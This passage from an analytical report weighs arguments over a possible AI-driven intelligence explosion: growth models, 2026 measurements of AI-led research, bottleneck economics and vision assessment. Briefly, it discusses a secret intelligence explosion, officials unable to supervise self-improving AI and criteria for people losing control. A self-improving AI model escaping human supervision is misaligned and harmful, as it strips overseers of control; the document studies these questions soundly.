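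Hanson trusted abstractions that economists had tested on past growth, and put little trust in concepts devised for an unprecedented case and never tested on a familiar one. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divided history into eras in which the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson therefore took the possibility of a singularity seriously, but he doubted that a single project could race ahead of everyone else, because in past transitions innovations had come from many places and rivals had bought, copied or built on them.

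Yudkowsky argued that the historical growth rates Hanson relied on can't be used to predict what would happen once a machine can redesign itself. Throughout that history, people improved their tools and institutions while the human brain stayed much the same, but a machine that redesigns itself would change the thing that does the inventing. Yudkowsky argued that steady growth would then need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Growth would fizzle out if returns diminished any faster and explode if they diminished any more slowly. In the model above, steady growth requires r to be exactly 1.

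Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a background model that gave him reason to discount the other's evidence. Hanson had only two past transitions to generalise from, and their causes are still in dispute. Yudkowsky had a plausible mechanism, but it was compatible with an r of either 0.5 or 2, and he had no data to determine which was right. More argument of the same kind was therefore unlikely to settle much.

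In one respect, AI development since then has been closer to what Hanson expected. Several rival companies now run the improvement loop, with thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues write that these companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Yudkowsky thought a small project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. However, his main claim is about what happens after machines take over the researchers' role, which they have not yet done.

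### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes what he calls the growth assumption, that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass human intelligence. He argues that such sustained growth is so unusual that its defenders need very strong evidence, and that the arguments of Chalmers and others fall well short of that standard.

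One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Returns diminished steeply, but an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort thus brought roughly five doublings of density, which corresponds to an r of about 5. If the chips themselves could have supplied the research effort, these figures would have implied an explosion. We can't infer r for AI software from chip making, but the example shows that Thorstad's evidence on ideas doesn't support his conclusion by itself.

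Thorstad also objects that computers have become exponentially more powerful while their performance at tasks such as chess has improved only at a steady rate. Whether the improvement is steady or exponential, however, depends on the scale. In the rating system that chess players use, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains a steady 400 points every decade improves its odds exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it is an equal problem for Chalmers, because if intelligence has no natural unit, it is unclear what a "proportionate" increase in it would be. The economic models avoid the problem by counting how much work AI systems do.

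Thorstad is right that physical limits prevent anything from growing for ever, but Ord replies that a hyperbola can still describe much of the growth if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. To succeed, the objection from physical limits would need evidence that the ceiling is low.

The remaining issue is bottlenecks. Thorstad argues that improving most parts of a process achieves little if one part stays slow. His critics do not yet have a good answer. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottlenecks created by tasks that are hard to automate, but they acknowledge that no one has data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow the rest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a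 robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, a large early harvest is little evidence that it can pick the rest of the apples.

### Where the loop stood in 2026

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on how the term is defined. METR (2026) found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI systems to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others only for improvement without human help. AI development already meets the loosest definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents that could write and edit entire files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per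 cent in May 2026.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 for work without AI to AL5 for work without a human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues give 1 per cent for March. None of the work measured reached AL5.

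The increase is striking, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. The index also measures who does the work, not how much sooner it gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, the work would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the true gain could be larger. But people still have to check what it produces, and the news site The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

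OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) discusses on his blog. At 250 working days a year, that would be about $150,000. OpenAI presumably thinks it benefits from this spending. Yet Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

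None of these figures shows that progress is feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why with an idea borrowed from epidemiology. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each improvement sets off a larger one in the next cycle if the number is above 1, and the effects die away if it is below 1. A company could double the productivity of its researchers and progress much faster without changing this number.

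### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues attempted a direct test. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On these assumptions, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

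Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 put their gain at about fourfold. That works out to about 9 per cent a point, but reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

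This conclusion depends heavily on r. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If r is about 1.8, the threshold falls to the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, so an r of 1.9 would put the loop just past it. But the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point, and r would then have to be about 3.5 to reach the threshold. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop had not reached the threshold on average since early 2025. The evidence is much weaker for the newest models, and two of the paper's nine authors describe the calibration for METR as "very loose".

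Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold, but they expect that newer systems are getting close. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that those who work for AI companies signed in a personal capacity.

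Much of their argument concerns the number of researchers. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers, but once AI systems match experts at a running cost similar to today's, the company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half of full automation. This result depends heavily on the condition about bottlenecks. If chips mattered enough to give labour a weight of only one half, every r in that range would be too low for progress to accelerate.

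Anthropic's scenarios range from a stall to full self-improvement, and The Decoder reports that the company thinks a stall unlikely because no curve has flattened so far. That is a poor reason, since a logistic curve hardly flattens while far below its ceiling. Measurements of the self-improvement loop would be better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI systems. They suggest a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

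## The view that bottlenecks and slow adoption set the pace

A tenfold speed-up of research inside an AI company would not by itself shorten a clinical trial, a planning inquiry or a hospital's purchasing cycle. People who expect continuity argue that steps like these set the pace of change, and that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Many of them accept that machines will keep improving, but have doubts about the later stages of a technology assessment, which cover how widely people will use the machines and what that use will change.

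### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this view its best-known statement in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). "Normal" does not mean minor, since they expect effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. They mean that AI will reach the economy by the same route as earlier general-purpose technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, illustrates the four stages of that route with software:

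- Researchers improve the methods, such as language models.
- Companies turn the methods into products, such as coding agents.
- Workers try the products and learn what they are good for.
- Firms, professions and laws reorganise around them.

Models improve quickly, but a usable product also has to be reliable. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test may succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, and a firm can then hand those tasks over. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, so someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team found no agent benchmark that distinguished between these two cases. The team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

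The last stage, in which organizations change how they work to suit the technology, is the slowest. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machinery through gears and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with electric power and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came after they sent power where they needed it, rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, and changed how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan estimates that these changes took 40 years. He thinks the equivalent stage for AI has hardly begun, even in software.

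A record benchmark score isn't evidence against this argument, which is about what happens after a model improves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that a disappointing model doesn't support it either. They reject technological determinism and call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", a position close to van de Poel's view that technology and society evolve together. They concede that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

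Narayanan still accepts one part of the idea of a singularity, the "prediction horizon" in Sandberg's list of meanings. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss a world in which AI runs whole companies. Narayanan expects that world to arrive gradually, but thinks nobody can usefully reason about it yet, just as nobody in the 1760s could have foreseen computers.

### The bottleneck sum

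The arithmetic behind this view is simple. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

If a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work 50 times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 1.6. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 21.6 days and is done about 4.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only make the project 5 times as fast.

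| Share of the work automated | Whole project, if that share goes 50 times faster | Limit, if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 14.5 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 34 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 50 times | None |

Software is close to the first row. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the job into three layers, which are deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it. Narayanan estimates that the middle layer, coding and debugging, was only about a third of the work to begin with. He also thinks the other two layers may be growing, because someone has to understand and answer for all the new code. If they grew by a fifth, the gain would fall from 1.5 times to about 1.24 times.

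Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies, where they call the bottlenecks weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Machines made farmers far more productive, for example, and food became cheap. Agriculture is now only about 1 per cent of the American economy, so doubling farm productivity again would add little to total output. If AI makes software and legal drafting equally cheap, people will spend most of their money on whatever AI can't supply, and growth will depend on how fast those things improve.

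### Ideas that get harder to find

Research could be one of the weak links. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose figures on chip making Thorstad used, found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

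At 2 per cent growth, income doubles in about 35 years, so each doubling of research effort has brought only about 0.37 of a doubling in income. The comparable figure for chips was about 5. Advocates of an explosion who generalise from computing to the economy are therefore relying on an unusually favourable case. If research effort began to double every six and a half years, growth would eventually rise to about 4 per cent a year, which would be remarkable but not a singularity.

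Growth of 30 per cent a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, would require research effort to double about every year. No country could train people that fast, but because programs can be copied, the expanding automated workforce that Chan and colleagues describe might grow at that rate for a time. They also observe that feedback loops are not new, since engineers have long used tools that run on better chips to design chips. Over decades, that loop produced rapid progress in computing but no explosive growth in the wider economy.

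### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu quantified the case for modest effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied four factors to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
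| Tasks that AI could affect, weighted by wages | 19.9% | Ratings of what language models could help with |
| Share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | The average of two experiments, which found 40% and 14% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | Industry data |

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 per cent of tasks, and multiplying the last two gives a saving of 14.4 per cent on each. The product of these results is 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu thought even this was too high because the experiments used tasks that were easy to learn, so he lowered it to 0.53 per cent.

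An advocate of rapid change would first dispute the 4.6 per cent. It relies on ratings of early language models and on the cost of vision systems, and agents that work for hours on their own could change both. But even if AI affected every task and every use were profitable, a saving of 14.4 per cent would add only about 1.4 per cent a year for a decade. To argue for explosive growth, the advocate has to reject the structure of the calculation, which has no factor for new inventions or for AI that improves AI. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate of the gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply, but he assumed that AI would not speed up the discovery of new ideas enough to matter within ten years.

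### Adoption and output in 2026

Adoption by firms has been steady. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, measured by the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Adoption would reach 80 per cent of firms in about ten years if it continued at that pace, or in about seven if it followed an S-curve. An earlier study, *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025), found that users were concentrated among larger firms and knowledge-intensive industries, as is typical early in an S-curve.

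Adoption looks much faster when it is measured by counting the workers who use AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. Anthropic sells AI, but the larger problem is that a worker who asks one question a week counts as a user. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, compare a similar figure, 40 per cent of American adults, with an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures date from 2024, and the share of hours is probably higher now.

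Data on output support the continuity view better. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The bottleneck calculation gives a figure close to the rise in releases. If coding is a third of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 27 per cent faster. The match may be partly luck, since 180 per cent is the top of a range and a release is a crude unit of output.

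Profits have also been slow to follow. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

The rapid growth in customers' spending on AI is evidence against this view. Sherwood News (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times (August 2026) put it above $40 billion. Reuters (August 2026), citing one source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July. Together that is over $100 billion, or about a third of one per cent of American GDP. Few products have grown so fast at this size, and firms seldom keep increasing their spending on something useless. Still, the total is small enough that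 even large benefits to the buyers could be hard to see in national statistics.

Weak productivity figures can fit both views for some time yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they are consistent with slow integration, but also with the early part of a "J-curve", in which firms spend time and money on reorganising before the gains appear. Electricity, too, took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. Advocates of rapid change can cite that delay as a reason to ignore today's flat profits, but it is also Narayanan's main evidence that adaptation is slow.

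### If machines can do every task

The main reply to the bottleneck argument (last row of the table above) is that a bottleneck needs some work that does not speed up, and a machine able to do every task would leave none. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek that Ord cites, examines how strong the feedback must be for growth to become explosive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds two themes in the wider literature: AI could restart the loop in which more ideas produce more researchers, and many models predict explosive growth once machines can substitute for labour.

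A stripped-down model shows why substitution matters so much. Let K be the stock of machines, which now do all the work, including research, and let A be their productivity. Output is AK, and owners invest a share s of it in more machines. Let E be all the research done so far, with A equal to E to the power r, as in the model of AI software. Then

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=sE^{r}K,\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=K \qquad\text{and so eventually}\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}\approx\frac{s}{1+r}\,E^{1+r}$$

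This is a hyperbola for any r above zero, even the 0.37 implied by Bloom's figures, because the machines build more machines as well as better ones.

If output also needs something machines can't multiply, such as land or work that only people may do, and this input has a weight of w, the same algebra gives an explosion only if r is greater than w. An r of 0.37 is too low if w is 0.535, labour's share in Acemoglu's calculation, but would be high enough if automation cut w to 0.2. The weak-link economists would answer that w doesn't stay low, because as machine-made goods become cheap, spending moves to whatever remains scarce and its weight rises again. The outcome therefore depends on whether the need for such inputs disappears entirely or only becomes small.

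Economists who take explosive growth seriously are far from certain of it. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed twelve arguments for and against it and gave even odds that growth would become roughly ten times faster by the end of the century, but they stressed their uncertainty. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that Davidson estimated in 2021 a more than 30 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30 per cent by 2100.

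Advocates of rapid change expect machines to do the work of adoption too. They suggest that a capable enough system could learn on the job, fit into a firm's existing routines and remove obstacles to its own deployment. For this reason, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI would be slow to spread.

This reply works for delays that come from a shortage of skilled labour. A bank that takes three years to replace its software because it can't find enough engineers would no longer have to wait. The reply works less well where the delay comes from physical or biological processes, or from the law. Narayanan's example is a new medical treatment, whose trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Even a cleverer researcher would have to wait five years to measure a five-year survival rate. But governments can shorten some of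 these delays. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, largely because companies ran steps in parallel that they normally take in turn. The length of a trial depends partly on biology and partly on choices about risk and expense, which people might make differently if a thousand promising drugs were waiting.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasts and risks, makes a different objection in her conversation with Narayanan. She argues that AI can't take over every job until the most cautious users, in fields such as medicine and law, accept it, but that the first explosive consequences can begin in just one place. She worries most about AI companies that apply their systems almost entirely to further AI research, and about harmful uses, which regulation does not slow in the same way. If she is right, the national adoption rate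 is the wrong measure for an assessor to track.

### What would separate the two sides

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI that automates its own research and soon surpasses people at everything. One of its authors and Kapoor spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. The two teams of authors then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025). It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper.

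Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because automating one part of a process leaves another part as the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Both thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group only narrowly held this view, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still fail to book a flight reliably. They agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

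Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about whether a laboratory can build strong AGI by itself. *AI 2027* says it can, once AI has automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system could only come from long experience of real work in real organisations, which would limit the pace of development. Benchmark scores and the next few years of economic growth will not settle the disagreement, because both sides make similar predictions about them.

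Narayanan has told Cotra that three developments would change his mind. The first is an agent that learns mainly from games and simulations and then handles messy real tasks well. The second is an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. The third, which he called "really strong evidence", is AI companies giving their own systems broad authority over teams, purchasing and large sums of money. Anthropic has found that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research and development work, which is a step in that direction, but people supervise that work, and it covers only one department's tasks.

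Software could provide an early test, since few laws restrict the industry's use of AI and its engineers were quick to adopt coding agents. If releases and downloads catch up with coding activity within two or three years, the steps around the coding were easier to shorten than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. If they still lag far behind while the models keep improving, the bottlenecks are real even where there is little regulation. Either result should be visible well before the economy-wide signs that the economist William Nordhaus has proposed looking for.

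## The view that a predicted singularity should be studied as a vision

*AI 2027* and its critics disagree about what machines will do. Many scholars of technology assessment would leave that question open and study the prediction itself. Once enough people take a prediction seriously, it affects spending, law and public attention, whether or not it comes true. These scholars therefore treat a coming singularity as a vision, a picture of the future that people use in the present. They practise *vision assessment*, which examines a claimed future for its assumptions, the interests behind it and its present effects, without forecasting whether it will happen. In van de Poel's terms, they see technology as a human construct.

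Visions of out-of-control AI have already had such effects. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe several in a review of research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. The Center also helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made AI companies legally liable. Legislators spent months on the bill, which covered models that did not yet exist, before the governor vetoed it.

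Germany's academy of science and engineering, acatech, argues in its position paper *Technology Futures* that no account of a future technology is objective, because every such account contains assumptions and value judgements. The academy wants people who offer these accounts as policy advice to disclose their values, agendas and interests.

### When "if" turns into "then"

The best-known case against taking visions at face value is the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), which describes a mistake he found throughout the ethics of new technology. A writer starts by saying that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Nordmann accepts that sentence. But the writer then drops the "if" and accuses anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder. The writer has concluded that we have a duty to support the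 research without any evidence that it can succeed.

People often drop the "if" from a forecast when they extrapolate a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. According to the minutes, patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or five letters, four years later. At a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at nearly the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that this treats "if present trends continue" as an assurance that they will. The arithmetic is also doubtful. If the speed rose by the same amount each year, patients would reach only about 22 letters a minute in 2020, but if it rose by the same percentage each year, they would reach the speed of speech in about 2013.

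But the forecast was less far-fetched than Nordmann thought. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of conversation. The implant reads signals for moving the mouth, so it doesn't refute Nordmann's doubts about machines that read thoughts.

Nordmann also accuses enthusiasts of reversing the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, and that we should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann read this as a slide from "we can't rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", and compared it with creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom's advice requires only that the possibility be likely enough to think about.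 AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, which makes his advice look more reasonable than Nordmann's comparison.

Nordmann's other main argument is that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for what is already happening. He gives the example of deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He thinks ethicists should study this treatment before they study mind-reading machines.

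Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008 that ethicists should work wherever they can protect the most value, which need not be on the most likely scenario. She pointed out that, under cost-benefit analysis, even a very unlikely harm is worth preparing for if it is severe enough. Suppose a future harm would be a thousand times as bad as a present one. At a probability of 1 per cent, it deserves ten times the weight of the present harm, but at 0.01 per cent it deserves only a tenth. Roache's principle is sound, but applying it to a singularity requires a probability, which people dispute.

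Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, answers that he does not object to thought experiments, because people who use them know that the premises are hypothetical. He objects to using such premises to prepare for real events. But Roache defends that use, so his answer does not refute her main point. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation is also useful because it can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

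### Which futures an assessor can prepare for

Nordmann's later paper distinguishes two meanings of "the future". The *trivial* future is a continuation of the world we know. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant because planes do crash, and planners can project sea levels from a trend already under way. A *non-trivial* future is a different era that depends on breakthroughs no one has made, and its inhabitants will have built the new technology into their lives and values. Nordmann argues that we can't anticipate such an era because we would have to know how society will change along the way. He also considers it paternalistic to judge the technology on behalf of the people who will live with it.

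He would rather treat a non-trivial future as a proposal. We can ask whether we would want to live in it, as tourists might ask about a foreign country, without asking whether it will happen. He adds that assessors who focus on the future overlook what is happening now. Fracking, an old idea, surprised policy makers who expected the latest research to determine where energy would come from.

David Guston, who promotes the "anticipatory governance" that Nordmann criticises, warns against becoming an "ethical ostrich" that hides from the future and so helps to perpetuate present injustices. Guston thinks people exercise their freedom when they try to anticipate the future, whereas Nordmann thinks they give it up by casting themselves as recipients of whatever technology brings.

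A singularity falls on both sides of Nordmann's distinction. Life among machines far more intelligent than people would certainly be a non-trivial future, but the share of AI research that AI systems lead, and the strength of the feedback from it, are facts about the present that an assessor can track. Nordmann's argument is therefore a good reason not to plan in detail for life after a singularity, but not a reason to stop watching for one.

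### The precedent of molecular nanotechnology

Assessors had faced a similar vision before. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a device that would position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions. Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, describes the version that alarmed the public, a tiny robot made mostly of diamond that builds copies of itself. If the number of robots doubled each round, there would be about a trillion after forty rounds. Because diamond is carbon, they would need carbon-rich raw material, such as sugar, wood or people. Enthusiasts hoped that such machines would bring global abundance. Like many accounts of a singularity, this vision involved a runaway process that would lead to either paradise or extinction.

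Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued from 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. He said a machine that controlled a reaction atom by atom would need more "fingers" than could fit in the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. The dispute ended in an exchange printed in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, with an introduction by Rudy Baum (*Nanotechnology*, 2003). Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley then agreed that assemblers could use something like enzymes, the molecules that carry out reactions in living cells. But he argued that enzymes need water, which would limit what assemblers could make.

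Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a June 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim about water. This is one side's account, and even if it is accurate, the failure of one objection doesn't show that anyone can build an assembler.

Meanwhile, Drexler's vision of molecular manufacturing was attracting money. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that lawmakers in Washington had this vision in mind, rather than products such as stain-free trousers, when they discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology. Some researchers who dismissed assemblers as fantasy may therefore have received part of their funding because of the vision they rejected.

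*Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004) introduces some of the ways scholars responded. Joachim Schummer compared how different groups, from science-fiction authors to business leaders, saw the ethical issues, and feared that interaction among these groups could lead to a backlash against science. Sven Ove Hansson developed a way to assess arguments about mere possibilities, for which standard risk assessment does not work. Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum argued that the ideas driving a technology have ethical effects whether or not anyone ever builds it. The paper *Nanoethics* traces many of the utopian and apocalyptic judgements of the time to the same outdated picture of self-replicating assemblers.

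No one has yet built a general-purpose assembler. Assessors who refused to plan for an age of abundance lost little, and those who studied the toxicity of nanoparticles were working on a real problem. But this is a single case, judged in hindsight. An assessor who had taken the same attitude toward language models in 2019 would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

### Assessing one singularity claim

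Armin Grunwald, a German scholar of technology assessment, proposed vision assessment in 2004 as a way to analyse, evaluate and help manage futuristic visions. A good test of this method is the claim by Chan and colleagues that AI progress could become ten times as fast soon after AI systems take over all AI research.

An assessor would begin by restoring the claim's conditions. It holds only if AI systems match expert researchers at an affordable running cost, if r, the return on research effort, stays high enough, and if no other bottleneck emerges. The assessor would then check whether these conditions are still included when others repeat the claim. InfoCom's Greek headline, for instance, kept the word "possible" before "intelligence explosion" but left out the conditions.

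The claim leaves out some conditions. The company has to keep its chips for research instead of using them to serve paying customers. Investors have to keep funding it, someone has to supply the electricity, and governments have to let the work continue. All of these depend on decisions that people could make differently.

The vision's sponsors are the paper's authors, who include academics and employees of AI companies. Their interests partly conflict. An AI company gains if investors believe it is close to an intelligence explosion. But the authors also want governments to step in, which could cost the company money, or help it by burdening smaller rivals even more.

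Nordmann would evaluate the vision by asking what it implies about the present and whether we want what it offers. Chan and colleagues imply that human researchers hold progress back, and that officials who work at human speed may be unable to supervise what replaces those researchers. People can discuss whether they want such a world without agreeing on how likely it is. For example, two people who put the chance of a tenfold acceleration at 5 per cent and 60 per cent could both insist that no company attempt it without outside inspectors.

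Finally, the assessor would compare the claim with alternatives, since acatech holds that there is never just one possible future. Anthropic's own scenarios, for example, include one in which progress stalls. For each alternative, the assessor would list the decisions that lead to it and who makes them. A legislator could use this list even without a predicted date.

But a government that followed every step would still not know whether r is 0.8 or 1.8. Knowing who sponsors a claim doesn't settle whether it is true, and a sponsor's interest in the claim is not evidence against it. If you think a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and a company that profits from it announces that it is true, your estimate should depend on how likely the company was to say so in either case. If it would make the announcement 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 80 per cent of the time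 when it is false, your estimate should rise to about 11 per cent. The company's interest makes its announcement very weak evidence for the claim, but gives you no reason to lower your estimate below 10 per cent.

Vision assessment can't entirely avoid forecasting. Karafyllis (2009), in *Facts or fiction*, criticises the method and stresses how close it is to scenario-building. Nordmann himself wants assessors to ask how credible a vision is, and they can't answer that without some view of what is feasible.

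### A review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues applied this kind of scrutiny to academic research. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for AI combined with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and for phrases such as "rogue AI". The searches returned 188 distinct results, of which they kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, with three questions in mind. They turned their findings into a checklist for anyone who has to judge such claims.

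| Question | What the reviewers found | What the checklist asks |
|---|---|---|
| How do authors define AI and link it to existential risk? | Mostly by comparing it with people. Many bring in consciousness or autonomy, and slip from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without defining it | Do the authors infer progress from games and benchmarks? By what criteria does AI become AGI? What would prove that people had lost control? |
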